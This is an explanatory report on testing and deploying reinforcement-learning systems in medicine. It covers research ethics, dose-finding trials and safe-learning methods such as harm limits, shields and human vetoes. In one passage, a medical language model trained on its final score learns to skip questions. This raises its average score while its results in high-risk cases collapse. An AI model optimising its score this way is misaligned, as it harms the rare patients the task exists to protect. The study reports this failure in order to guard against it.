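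An unrecorded factor with only a modest link to both the treatment and the risk of death could explain the whole association. The researchers calculated that a ratio of about 1.46 for each link would be enough (the E-value). One such factor could be how soon doctors controlled the source of the infection, which the data did not include. The association also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or gave every part of the score equal weight.

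Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, raise another problem with the score. It subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, so repeated reductions could outweigh a death. Vasopressin often allows doctors to reduce norepinephrine, so using it could raise the score even if it saved no lives. They also note that the researchers compared the system with simple rules that start vasopressin later than current evidence suggests, which made the rules easier to beat.

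In randomised trials, patients given vasopressin or similar drugs had about 5% fewer deaths, with an uncertainty range from 13% fewer to 4% more. Starting the drug at the right time might produce a larger benefit, but the 2025 study can't establish this. The study is a good reason to run a trial of earlier vasopressin. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to use the system in real clinical settings.

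### Practising on simulated patients

Researchers can use a simulator to give a virtual patient any dose and see what happens. The UVA/Padova simulator contains 300 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, who differ in traits such as insulin sensitivity and how fast their stomachs empty. The FDA accepts tests on it in place of animal studies for devices such as the artificial pancreas, which adjusts insulin automatically. A successful test can help a developer reach human trials, but it doesn't replace them.

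A simulator built from hospital records is less reliable, because it can reproduce the confounding in those records. If doctors gave more insulin to patients whose glucose was already rising for an unrecorded reason, the simulator may underestimate how strongly insulin lowers glucose, and a policy trained on it could recommend too much insulin.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* tests a common way of preparing patient records, using 30 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator. Researchers usually divide a patient's care into equal time steps, as the AI Clinician's developers did, and average the measurements within each step. Suppose a patient's glucose rises at 9:10 and a nurse increases the insulin at 9:24. If both fall in a step from 8:00 to 12:00, the prepared data may show the insulin increase as a response to glucose before 8:00,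 and the high glucose as a result of the increase. In real intensive-care records, the paper reports this reversal in more than 70% of cases where staff adjusted insulin after a high or low reading.

In the simulated trial, an AI agent acted as a competent but imperfect doctor, adjusting insulin at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers trained three learning algorithms on its records, using either the original timing or equal steps, then tested the resulting policies on new virtual patients. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated doctor, and some did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. Off-policy evaluation did not reveal the problem. On data with two-hour or four-hour steps, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

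Real patients might be less affected, because their records contain more information than the simulator provides and real doctors don't time their decisions at random. Still, the AI Clinician and many later sepsis systems used four-hour steps, and an evaluation on the same prepared records could easily have missed the damage.

### Language models in synthetic cases

Developers can also train language models on invented patients. Murphy and Saenz (2026) did this with a small medical model, MedGemma-4B, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*. In each case the model could ask about individual findings before choosing what to do, and it lost 0.03 points for each question. The value of its choice depended on the patient's hidden condition. Because Murphy and Saenz had written all the rules, they could calculate the best possible strategy and compare the model with it.

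One task involved patients with chest or abdominal pain. The best strategy used about four questions per case. The table compares the original model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. One version received only the final score during training, and the other also received credit for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition.

| | Average score | Score in high-risk cases | Questions per case |
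|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Trained on the final score only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Also given credit for useful questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |

Training on the final score alone raised the average score but made the model worse in the most dangerous cases. The model learned to ask fewer questions, which saved points with most patients, and emergencies were too rare to affect the average much. The same thing happened in a prescription-refill task after the model had first learned from careful examples. Further training on the final score more than halved the number of questions it asked and raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.431, but its score in high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032.

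The high-risk results are very uncertain because only two of the 60 test cases in the pain task and seven of the 60 in the refill task were high-risk. Murphy and Saenz used one small model and repeated only the main pain comparison across several training runs. The simulated patients gave perfectly reliable yes-or-no answers, and no clinical experts had validated the scores. Murphy and Saenz therefore warn against treating any of the trained models as suitable for patients.

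### Running the system silently

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. This can reveal practical faults that don't show up in old records. For example, the AI Clinician's developers acknowledged that some laboratory results in their data would not have been available when doctors had to decide, so on a live ward the system would have to make its recommendation without them. A silent trial also shows how often the system would raise an alarm and whether its recommendations change when the hospital's patients change.

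Later tests can show whether the silent system's diagnosis was right, but its treatment advice remains untested whenever the doctor does something else. If a system recommended vasopressin for 87 patients in 100 and doctors gave it to 31, at least 56 would go without the recommended drug, and nobody would learn how they would have fared with it. The problem grows over time because, once the doctor departs from the system's advice, the patient's later condition reflects the doctor's treatment. The system is then advising on situations that might not have arisen under its own policy.

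A silent trial also can't show how staff would respond to the advice. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that clinicians may accept, change, delay or ignore a recommendation, so the care patients receive depends on both the clinician and the system. Alerts that distract staff could make a good policy harmful, while doctors might limit the harm from a poor one by rejecting its worst suggestions.

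### What each kind of evidence can justify

Zhao arranges the evidence for a healthcare system that uses reinforcement learning into six rungs. The right-hand columns below show what success at each rung can reasonably justify and what it leaves uncertain.

| Rung | Typical evidence | What it can justify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Formulation | Clinicians review the possible actions and the score | Looking for suitable data | Whether the data can answer the question |
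| 2. Identification | Checks for confounding, missing data and rarely used treatments | Comparing policies on those records | Whether a new policy is better |
| 3. Estimation | Several off-policy estimates, with their uncertainty | Dropping weak policies and pursuing promising ones | Whether the estimates depend on a few choices or patients |
| 4. Stress testing | Different scores, patient groups and conditions | Planning a study on live cases | How the system and staff perform together |
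| 5. Prospective study | Silent trials, limited use and controlled trials | Use in similar settings, if a controlled trial shows a benefit | Whether the benefit will last or extend to other hospitals |
| 6. Lifecycle | Monitoring and repeated checks after launch | Continued use | How the system will perform after further changes |

Evidence from a higher rung adds to evidence from the lower ones but doesn't replace it. The fifth rung covers a wide range of evidence, so it matters which kind a developer has. A successful silent trial may justify showing the system's advice to doctors, who can still reject it, but it doesn't justify letting the system treat patients alone.

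By this standard, the 2018 study of the AI Clinician reached the third rung, enough to justify more research but not to show that the system would save lives. The vasopressin study went further by adding stress tests, but some of its results did not hold up in them. The Shanghai insulin system reached the fifth rung, but only with a small trial with no comparison group.

Zhao argues that the evidence required should increase with how immediate and irreversible an action's effects are. A system that sends toothbrushing reminders can reasonably start learning from its users after modest preparation. A system that doses insulin or vasopressin should first learn as much as it can from records and simulators, which can give it a sensible starting policy and rule out some dangerous doses. But records and simulators can't show whether a treatment that doctors rarely use would work better. Finding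 that out requires a small supervised study or a method that limits harm while the system learns.

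## When is it fair to expose patients to something still being learned?

Even a small supervised study exposes some patients to a treatment that may be worse than the usual one. Medical ethics generally allows this if the patients agree, if experts don't yet know which treatment is better, and if the researchers limit the harm. Drug trials have set numerical limits on harm, which makes them a useful precedent for AI systems that learn on patients.

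### Research, treatment and consent

US rules on medical research grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor black men with syphilis to keep observing the disease. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects responded with *The Belmont Report* (1979), which separates medical practice, aimed solely at benefiting the patient being treated, from research, aimed at producing knowledge that applies more widely. Anything with an element of research needs independent review, and people should normally take part only if they agree after learning its purpose, risks and alternatives.

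By this definition, a doctor who raises a patient's insulin from 10 to 12 units because 10 was too little is practising medicine, while a system that gives the same 12 units partly to find out what later patients should get is doing research.

The National Commission also asked who bears the risks of research and who benefits. In the 19th and early 20th centuries, researchers mostly used poor patients on public wards, while the better care that resulted went mainly to private patients. A company that let its AI system learn in a public hospital and then sold it mainly to expensive private clinics would repeat that injustice.

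Hospitals seek much less specific consent from patients treated by trainees. These patients usually sign a general form saying that trainees may take part in their care. US residents must also tell patients their role, but they don't have to say how many times they have done a procedure, such as placing a central line, or how those attempts went. Federal guidance recommends that surgical consent forms state whether residents will do important parts of the operation. Since 2024, the guidance has also directed hospitals to get specific consent before trainees do intimate examinations for practice, especially on patients under anaesthetic.

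Letting a resident place a central line is fairly easy to justify because the patient needs the line anyway, the resident is trying to do what is best for that patient, and a supervisor can step in. An intimate examination done for practice doesn't benefit the patient, so it requires separate consent. An AI system that explores while dosing insulin has something in common with both cases. The patient needs the insulin, but the system may choose a dose other than the one it predicts will be best. Patients should at least know that. If the system is locked and a doctor checks its doses, its use is much closer to care by a supervised resident.

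### Do patients have a duty to help medicine learn?

Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013), in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, argue that the line between research and practice is too sharp. They want hospitals to learn continuously from the care they give, and they object that current rules protect patients from research but not from bad ordinary care. For example, concerns about research ethics nearly stopped the expansion of a programme that had saved thousands of lives by preventing central-line infections, yet few people raised ethical concerns about the roughly 30,000 Americans a year dying of those infections. According to The Hastings Center's *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research* (2013), one of these critics was the main architect of the current framework.

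Faden and colleagues propose seven obligations that would apply whether or not an activity counts as research. Health professionals and institutions should respect patients' rights, respect clinicians' judgement, give each patient the best care, avoid burdens such as extra visits, reduce unjust inequalities and keep learning. The seventh obligation is for patients to contribute to that learning, because they benefit from what earlier patients contributed.

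This duty would require patients to let a hospital study their anonymised records if it kept the data secure, but not to join a randomised trial of a new device, which would still need their express consent. The argument therefore supports offline learning much more strongly than exploration by a new dosing system.

Exploration may be fair where the choice matters little to the patient. Faden and colleagues note that for most patients, little evidence favours one first-line blood pressure drug over another. A system that chose among those drugs and learned from the results would probably leave patients almost no worse off, and a clear notice might be enough. But patients' duty to contribute to this learning depends on their sharing in the benefits. It is weaker if a company owns what the system learns and the patients' own hospital later can't afford the product.

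### Equipoise

Consent doesn't entitle a doctor to offer a treatment the doctor knows is worse. Researchers therefore require equipoise, which means genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, pointed out that hardly any trial could go ahead if equipoise required exactly balanced evidence. Researchers usually start a trial because they have some reason to favour the new treatment, and the first few results will favour one treatment or the other.

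Freedman proposed a weaker condition, clinical equipoise, which holds as long as expert clinicians disagree about which treatment is better. Individual researchers may strongly prefer one treatment, provided they recognise that competent colleagues prefer the other. The trial must also be designed so that, if it succeeds, it can be expected to settle the disagreement. A trial too small to convince anyone would fail this requirement.

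Freedman argues that a researcher's hunch has no standing in medical ethics if it wouldn't convince colleagues, even if the researcher would want the new treatment for their own family. That may be right about what doctors may offer, but it is less convincing about what they should disclose. A patient might object that what matters is the chance of getting better, and that a hunch is some evidence about it. They could reasonably want to know that most of the trial's doctors favour one treatment.

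An AI system that updates after every patient will almost never rate two treatments as exactly equal. It could still respect clinical equipoise if it experimented only with treatments that competent doctors disagree about. For a given patient, 10 and 12 units of insulin might both be defensible, while 40 would not.

### How much harm a dose-finding trial permits

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials before approval. In Phase 1, researchers look for a tolerable dose, usually in a few dozen people. In Phase 2, they look for signs that the drug works, in perhaps a few hundred patients. In Phase 3, they compare it with existing treatment or a placebo in hundreds or thousands of patients.

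Phase 1 cancer trials mostly enrol patients whose standard treatments have failed. Before the trial, the researchers define which side effects are serious enough to count against a dose, such as a dangerous fall in white blood cells. Many trials then follow the 3+3 rule:

1. Three patients receive the lowest dose, and the researchers watch them for several weeks.
2. If none of them has a serious side effect, the next three patients receive the next higher dose.
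3. If one of the three has a serious side effect, three more patients receive the same dose. The trial moves up only if all three of these patients avoid one.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have serious side effects, the trial stops going up. The researchers recommend the highest dose at which no more than one patient in six had one.

If p is the true rate of serious side effects at a dose, the chance that the trial moves up to the next dose is (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³. The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients has a serious side effect, and the second is the chance that exactly one of them does and none of the next three do.

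| True rate of serious side effects | Chance that the trial moves to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule is simple enough to use without a statistician, but when a dose seriously harms half the patients, the rule still raises the dose about one time in six. It also includes no explicit statement of the rate of harm the researchers consider acceptable.

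In the continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced in 1990, researchers first choose a target rate of toxicity, often between 20% and 33%, and estimate the rate for each dose. After each patient or small group, they update the estimates and give the next patients the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target.

Suppose the target is 25% and the researchers consider three possibilities equally likely:

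| Dose | Side effects if the drug is mild | If it is as expected | If it is harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| 4 | 25% | 45% | 65% |

Three patients take dose 2 and none has a serious side effect. The chance of this is 0.95³, or 86%, if the drug is mild, 73% if it is as expected and 42% if it is harsh. Dividing each figure by their sum gives new probabilities of 43% for mild, 36% for as expected and 21% for harsh. The estimated rate for dose 3 is now 0.43 × 10% + 0.36 × 25% + 0.21 × 45%, or about 23%. This is closer to the target than the estimate for any other dose, so the next three patients take dose 3.

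If one of these patients has a serious side effect, the estimate for dose 3 rises to about 25% and the trial stays at that dose. If two do, it rises to 34%, while the estimate for dose 2 is 17.5%. Dose 2 is now closer to the target, so the trial goes back down. Real trials use a continuous range of possibilities instead of three, and usually forbid skipping a dose that nobody has tried.

Medical researchers rarely write down how often they are willing to cause serious harm while they learn. A target of 25% is defensible in these trials because the patients are gravely ill, have few alternatives and have agreed to the risk. Many of the side effects are also treatable, and a cancer drug that causes none may be too weak to work. Letting a learning system cause severe low blood glucose in 25% of hospital patients would be indefensible, because doctors can already dose insulin far more safely.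 Its developers could still copy the trials' method by defining the harm in advance, choosing a much lower rate and updating the estimates after each patient.

### The TGN1412 trial

In March 2006, researchers at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, to people for the first time. Six healthy men received it and two received a placebo. The dose was about 500 times lower than one that had seemed safe in monkeys. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, but symptoms took about an hour to appear, so most of the men had received the drug before the first fell ill. All six suffered multiple organ failure. They survived, though one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

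European regulators now expect researchers to give a new drug to one person first and wait long enough to see a reaction before treating the next. If the London researchers had done this, they would have discovered the danger after harming one man instead of six.

### Who can stop a trial

In larger trials, results come in while new patients are still joining. An independent data monitoring committee, usually doctors and a statistician, reviews the results at planned intervals without showing them to the doctors treating the patients. It can recommend stopping the trial if the new treatment is doing harm or has already proved clearly better.

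The committee needs strict limits for stopping a trial early. If it tested the results five times at the usual 5% level, it would wrongly find a difference between two equally good treatments about 14% of the time. Under the commonly used O'Brien–Fleming limits, a trial with five looks stops at the first only if chance would produce such a large difference in about one in 200,000 trials. The limit is about one in 120 at the third look and one in 24 at the last. Committees often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because patients shouldn't have to keep suffering until the proof is overwhelming.

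Freedman objects that doctors can't escape their duty to use relevant information by agreeing not to see it. The arrangement is easier to defend under clinical equipoise. The committee then has to judge when the results are strong enough that no open-minded clinician who knew them would still prefer the losing treatment.

### Learning from very few deaths

In 1985, doctors in Michigan published a trial designed to spare patients the worse treatment without waiting for a committee to stop the study. It tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, on newborns whose lungs were failing. The doctors believed at least 80% of such babies died with conventional treatment and didn't want to keep assigning half of them to it.

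Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, explains that the procedure was equivalent to drawing balls from an urn that began with one ball for each treatment. If a baby survived, the doctors added a ball for the treatment it had received. If it died, they added one for the other treatment. The first baby received ECMO and survived, so the urn held two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second baby had a one in three chance of receiving conventional treatment, received it, and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The next eight babies all received ECMO and survived, and by the tenth baby the chance of conventional treatment had fallen to one in 11. Two more babies then received ECMO outside the planned sample, and both survived.

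The Michigan team had calculated that ten babies would be enough to pick the better treatment 95% of the time, if survival differed by at least 40 percentage points. But Ware and a colleague pointed out that if the two treatments were equally good, the design would still favour ECMO half the time. The only baby who received conventional treatment was the sickest in the trial. Another hospital had reported that all 15 of its babies survived with a modified form of conventional treatment.

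Ware and colleagues in Boston therefore ran a second trial. They assigned babies at random in roughly equal numbers until four in one group had died, then gave every later baby the other treatment. The fourth death came after 19 babies had been assigned. Ware calculated that the probability that ECMO was the worse treatment was by then only about 1%. A much larger British trial followed, and its steering committee stopped it early on the advice of the data monitoring committee, according to *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996).

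| Trial | Deaths with conventional treatment | Deaths with ECMO |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Boston, random assignment | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Boston, ECMO only | none treated | 1 of 20 |
| United Kingdom | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

The statistician Donald Berry, in a comment published with Ware's article, argued that the earlier evidence was already sufficient and that assigning babies to conventional treatment in Boston was unethical. Other statisticians thought Ware should have continued random assignment even after the fourth death. The Boston results give some support to those who doubted the earlier evidence. In 1982 and 1983, 11 of 13 similar babies at the Boston hospitals died with conventional treatment, compared with four of the ten who received it in the trial. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, but Ware acknowledges that the team found the 13 by looking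 for a group with high mortality.

If the British babies assigned to conventional care had died at the same rate as those assigned to ECMO, about 30 would have died instead of 54. Those 24 deaths were avoidable if the Michigan trial had already settled the matter. But if experts still reasonably disagreed, the British trial met Freedman's condition, and its evidence could persuade doctors who had doubted the smaller trials.

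Consent was also a problem. In both American trials, doctors asked for consent only from the parents of babies assigned to ECMO. They did not want to frighten parents by asking permission for invasive surgery that their baby might not receive. As a result, the parents of the 11 babies assigned to conventional treatment, five of whom died, had no say in whether their child took part. Two ethics boards approved this in Boston, but Ware concedes that it raises difficult questions.

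The Michigan trial had only one death, which is partly why it convinced few sceptics. A system that abandons a treatment after one failure can't show how bad the treatment is. That may not matter if the system only has to choose well for its own patients, but it matters a great deal to a hospital or regulator deciding whether the system's choice was right or just lucky.

Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, report that critics still cite the Michigan trial as a reason not to shift patients towards the treatment that is doing better. They think no general verdict is possible, because there are many ways to shift patients and some recent cancer trials have done so successfully. The number of future patients who will depend on the result also matters. For a common disease, a clear result may be worth more than a small benefit to the people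 in the trial, but a trial for a very rare disease may include most of the patients who will ever have it.

Ware mentions another weakness of shifting allocation. If later patients are healthier than earlier ones, the treatment that most of them receive will look better than it is. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping a minimum share of patients on each treatment throughout and comparing only patients treated at about the same time. But the minimum share means that some patients will continue to receive the treatment that seems worse.

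### Staged testing for surgery and AI

The IDEAL framework adapts the phases of drug trials to surgery, where surgeons improve with practice and often change an operation as they learn. In stage 1, a surgeon tries a new operation on one or a few patients. In stage 2a, a small group of surgeons refines it and records each change. In stage 2b, more surgeons use it, so that researchers can study how quickly surgeons learn it and can agree on a version to test. Stage 3 compares that version with current treatment, and stage 4 follows patients over the long term.

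*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar path for AI and provides a checklist, DECIDE-AI, for the first studies in which an AI's advice affects patients.

| What the stage must show | Drug | Operation | AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough promise to justify involving patients | Laboratory and animal tests | IDEAL stage 0 | Tests on stored cases, then a silent trial |
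| Acceptable safety and signs of usefulness on a small scale | Phases 1 and 2 | IDEAL stages 1, 2a and 2b | Early live study, reported using DECIDE-AI |
| Results that compare well with current care | Phase 3 | IDEAL stage 3 | Large comparative trial |
| Continued safety in ordinary use | Phase 4 | IDEAL stage 4 | Monitoring |

Under the 27-item checklist, researchers should state which version of the AI they used, how they defined a significant error, what harm occurred, how often clinicians departed from the AI's advice and why, and how the clinicians' performance changed with practice. If the developers changed the AI during the study, researchers should report when, why and what happened to the results. The experts who drew up the checklist disagreed about such changes. They can be useful in an early study, but in a large comparative trial they may make the results impossible to interpret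 unless the protocol provided for them.

DECIDE-AI doesn't set a permitted error rate or require a comparison group, and a badly designed study can still follow it. It also covers only AI that supports a person's decision. For an AI that acts alone, it would leave out the most important question, which is how much harm to accept before someone switches it off.

### Where software differs from drugs

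Dose-finding works because harm generally rises with the dose, so researchers can start with a low dose and raise it until they reach the limit of acceptable harm. An AI system has no single equivalent of a dose. Developers can restrict how far its recommendations depart from a doctor's, which patients it treats or how closely someone watches it, but evidence that one restriction can be loosened safely is only weak evidence that another can. A system that is safe for stable patients under close supervision might be dangerous for unstable patients under the same supervision.

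Small first studies are also less informative about AI than about drugs. A study of six patients has an 82% chance of including at least one serious harm if a drug seriously harms 25% of patients, but only about a 6% chance of including a grave error if an AI makes one in 1% of cases. An early live study can still reveal that staff misunderstand the AI or that it receives the wrong data.

Trial results also transfer less reliably between hospitals for an AI system than for a drug. A drug contains the same molecule everywhere, but Vasey and colleagues warn that even small differences between an AI's training data and the patients it is used on can change its performance considerably. The AI's effect also depends on the people who use it, and their trust in it changes with experience. A successful trial in one hospital is therefore a reason to shorten the early study in the next, but not to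 skip it.

The precaution that followed TGN1412 may be even more important for software, because one system can treat many people before anyone notices a problem. If an AI assesses 500 patients a day and a missed diagnosis takes two weeks to discover, it will have assessed 7,000 patients before anyone learns of the first miss. A hospital should start with a few patients and wait at least as long as the slowest serious harm takes to appear before adding more.

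## How can a system learn on patients while its mistakes stay within a limit?

Starting with a few patients limits how many people an AI system can harm before anyone notices, but staff still need a rule for what the system may try on each patient. Dose-finding trials use a target rate of side effects. Computer scientists have developed several comparable methods for reinforcement learning, some of which limit average harm while others forbid particular actions. All rely on assumptions that may fail on a hospital ward.

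### Putting a price on harm

An insulin system that earns points for good glucose readings and loses points for dangerous ones may accept a few dangerous readings in exchange for many good ones. A constrained Markov decision process restricts this trade by counting harm separately and capping it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the problem as

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

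Here π is the policy, J(π) is its expected total score, J_C(π) is its expected total harm and d is the limit. For an insulin system, d might be 0.02 episodes of low blood glucose per patient, or two per 100 patients.

A common way to solve the problem, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, is to charge the system a price λ for harm. The system then maximises

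J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

During training, the price rises when expected harm is above the limit and falls when it is below, though never to less than zero.

Suppose an insulin system can choose among three policies, and the limit is two low-glucose episodes per 100 patients:

| Policy | Patients in the target range, per 100 | Low-glucose episodes, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 1 |
| Moderate | 76 | 2 |
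| Bold | 80 | 5 |

The system earns a point for each patient in the target range and loses a penalty for each episode. The penalty starts at zero, so the system chooses the bold policy, which earns 80 points per 100 patients, compared with 76 for the moderate one. After every 100 patients, the penalty rises by 0.1 for each episode above the limit or falls by 0.1 for each one below it. The bold policy causes five episodes, three more than the limit, so the penalty rises by 0.3 each round and reaches 1.5 after five rounds. The bold policy is then worth 80 − 5 × 1.5, or 72.5 points, and the moderate policy, which causes two episodes, is worth 76 − 2 × 1.5, or 73. The system switches to the moderate policy, and the penalty stops changing because that policy exactly meets the limit.

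By then, 500 patients have had 25 episodes, although the limit allowed only 10. If the system treats many more patients, the average will still approach the limit because the 15 extra episodes are spread over more people, but this doesn't help the first 500. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves more generally that the long-run average meets the limit provided the penalty doesn't keep rising at a steady rate, but the proof doesn't bound the number of individual runs that breach it.

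Breaches while the price is still adjusting do no harm in a simulator, but they are a serious problem on a ward. Achiam and colleagues try to prevent them by restricting how much the policy can change at each update. They prove that expected harm after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits the size of the change, γ is the weight of each reading relative to the one before, and ε is the most that switching to the new policy for one action could change expected harm in any situation. If γ is 0.9, as in the Shanghai insulin system, δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, expected harm could exceed the limit by up to 1.27 episodes per patient, which makes a limit of 0.02 almost meaningless. The true excess may be far smaller, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Halving the 1.27 requires cutting δ to a quarter of its value, which slows learning.

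Tests on simulated robots have given mixed results. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), methods that adjust a penalty kept to their limits more consistently than Achiam and colleagues' method in one set of tasks. In the *SteinGate* (2026) tests, the penalty-based methods stayed above the limit for long periods, and Achiam and colleagues' method was often close to or above it. A hospital therefore can't assume that a system will stay within its harm limit just because its developers trained it with one.

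### Staying close to current care

A fixed limit on harm takes no account of how well patients would have done without the AI system. Conservative bandits tie the limit to current care. In a bandit problem, each choice affects only its own result, as when a system picks one of several drugs for each new patient. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require that after any number of patients t,

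total expected successes ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

where μ₀ is the success rate of the current treatment and α is the permitted loss.

Suppose the current treatment succeeds in 90% of patients and the system may lose at most 5% of those successes. The current treatment would give an expected 90 successes in the first 100 patients, so the system must keep the expected number at or above 95% of that, or 85.5. Nobody knows how well an untested treatment works, so the system assumes that it always fails. If k patients receive it, the expected number of successes is 0.9 × (100 − k). To keep this number at or above 85.5, the system can give the untested treatment to at most five of the first 100 patients.

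The system can't test the new treatment on the first five patients. Each patient on the current treatment adds 0.9 expected successes and the rule requires 0.855, which leaves a surplus of 0.045. If the new treatment always fails, each patient who gets it uses up 0.855, the surplus from 19 patients on the current treatment. The system can therefore test the new treatment on the 20th, 40th, 60th, 80th and 100th patients.

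The restriction loosens as good results accumulate. Once they are strong enough to conclude that the new treatment works in at least 60% of patients, each test takes only 0.255 from the savings, and 15 patients in 100 can receive the new treatment. Once they support a success rate of at least 85.5%, there is no limit on how often the system can use it. Wu and colleagues prove that the restriction adds to regret, because it delays the switch to a better treatment. In the worst case, halving the permitted loss roughly doubles the added regret, and no other algorithm can do much better.

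The guarantee applies to the running total, not to each patient. After giving 1,900 patients the current treatment, the system could give the next 100 a treatment that never works and still stay within the limit. A hospital could prevent this by also capping the number of tests per week. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule that every choice must have an expected result close to that of current care. In the example, no patient could receive a treatment with an expected success rate below 85.5%. The system could then try something new only if it could already predict from the results of other treatments that the new one would meet this minimum. That might be possible for 11 units of insulin after many patients have taken 10, but not for an unrelated drug.

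The success rate of current care also varies between patients. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) allows for this by comparing each choice with what current care would have achieved in the same case. Good results from treating mostly mild cases then couldn't justify reckless experiments on severely ill patients.

These limits apply to expected results, which nobody observes. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to actual results, but it assumes that the current treatment gives the same known result every time. The results of real treatments vary, so if the current treatment fails in 10% of patients, there is a 10% chance that the first patient's result would breach such a limit even without any experiment.

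### Blocking listed actions

A shield is separate software that stops a learning system from taking forbidden actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that can be placed before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it would break a rule.

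The rules can cover sequences of actions as well as single ones. Suppose a hospital forbids any insulin dose above 20 units. A system could still give 15 units three times in an hour, so the hospital should also limit the total over several hours. Alshiekh and colleagues write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what may or must happen over time.

A shield works from the first patient, however little the system has learned, so it is well suited to preventing tenfold overdoses and reactions from known allergies. But it can't block a harm that nobody listed, and it can fail when a glucose sensor is faulty. A strict shield can also cause harm. The rule above would leave glucose too high in patients who need more than 20 units.

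### Expanding from a known safe dose

SafeOpt is a method for finding a good setting, such as a dose, without trying any that is likely to be unsafe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) explains how it works for small drones. The system starts from a setting known to be safe and uses the test results to estimate which others are safe. It narrows these to the settings that might be the best or might show that more settings are safe, then tests the one whose result is most uncertain.

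Suppose 10 units of insulin before a standard meal bring a patient's glucose down to 110 mg/dL at its lowest. It must not fall below 70, and doctors believe that each extra unit lowers the figure by at most 10. On that assumption, doses up to 14 units are safe. The system tries 14, and the lowest reading is 95, which allows 16. At 16 units the lowest reading is 82, which allows 17. At 17 units it is 76. One more unit might bring it to 66, so the system stops there. The real method also allows for random variation between readings, so it guarantees safety only with high probability.

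The promise depends on the doctors' belief about how strongly insulin acts. If each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 20, the jump from 10 to 14 units brings it to 30, which can be fatal. An increase of one unit would have brought it to 90 and revealed the mistake. Electrical stimulation of the brain carries the same danger. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* warns that slightly too much current in the wrong place can cause a seizure, and that sensitivity differs between patients. In its simulations, standard search methods tested the extremes of the permitted range too often.

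*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes how doctors used an algorithm related to SafeOpt on one person with tetraplegia. In 564 tests over ten weeks, they looked for patterns of spinal stimulation that improved grip without painful or harmful effects. The doctors were confident that the system had found all the safe patterns after 300 to 400 tests. This treatment suits the method unusually well because staff could test hundreds of settings on the same person, which few drugs would allow.

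*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends cautious expansion from single settings to whole policies. The system draws many plausible models of how the world responds and uses only policies that keep expected harm below the limit in all of them. For insulin, some models would describe very sensitive patients. As data rule out the worst models, the system can use bolder policies. Vignola and colleagues stress that no policy can be certified as safe without some prior knowledge, and they assume at least one policy that is safe under every model considered at the start. Their proof may require a very large number of models. They found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover using so few.

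### Giving a human a veto

A person can also watch the system as it learns and block dangerous actions before they take effect. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari video games, with one outcome in each defined as a catastrophe. For about four hours, a human watched a slowed-down game, replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones and penalized the system for each attempt. A second program, the Blocker, learned to imitate the human's decisions and then took over.

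With oversight, the system learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well with no catastrophes, compared with more than 10,000 in each game without oversight. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, the rate fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 per frame of play to 0.0001.

Large penalties without a veto didn't work as well, because the system never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, it would avoid them for a while, gradually forget how bad they were, and then cause another. If a dosing system forgot in the same way, a good record wouldn't make it safe to remove the veto while the system was still learning.

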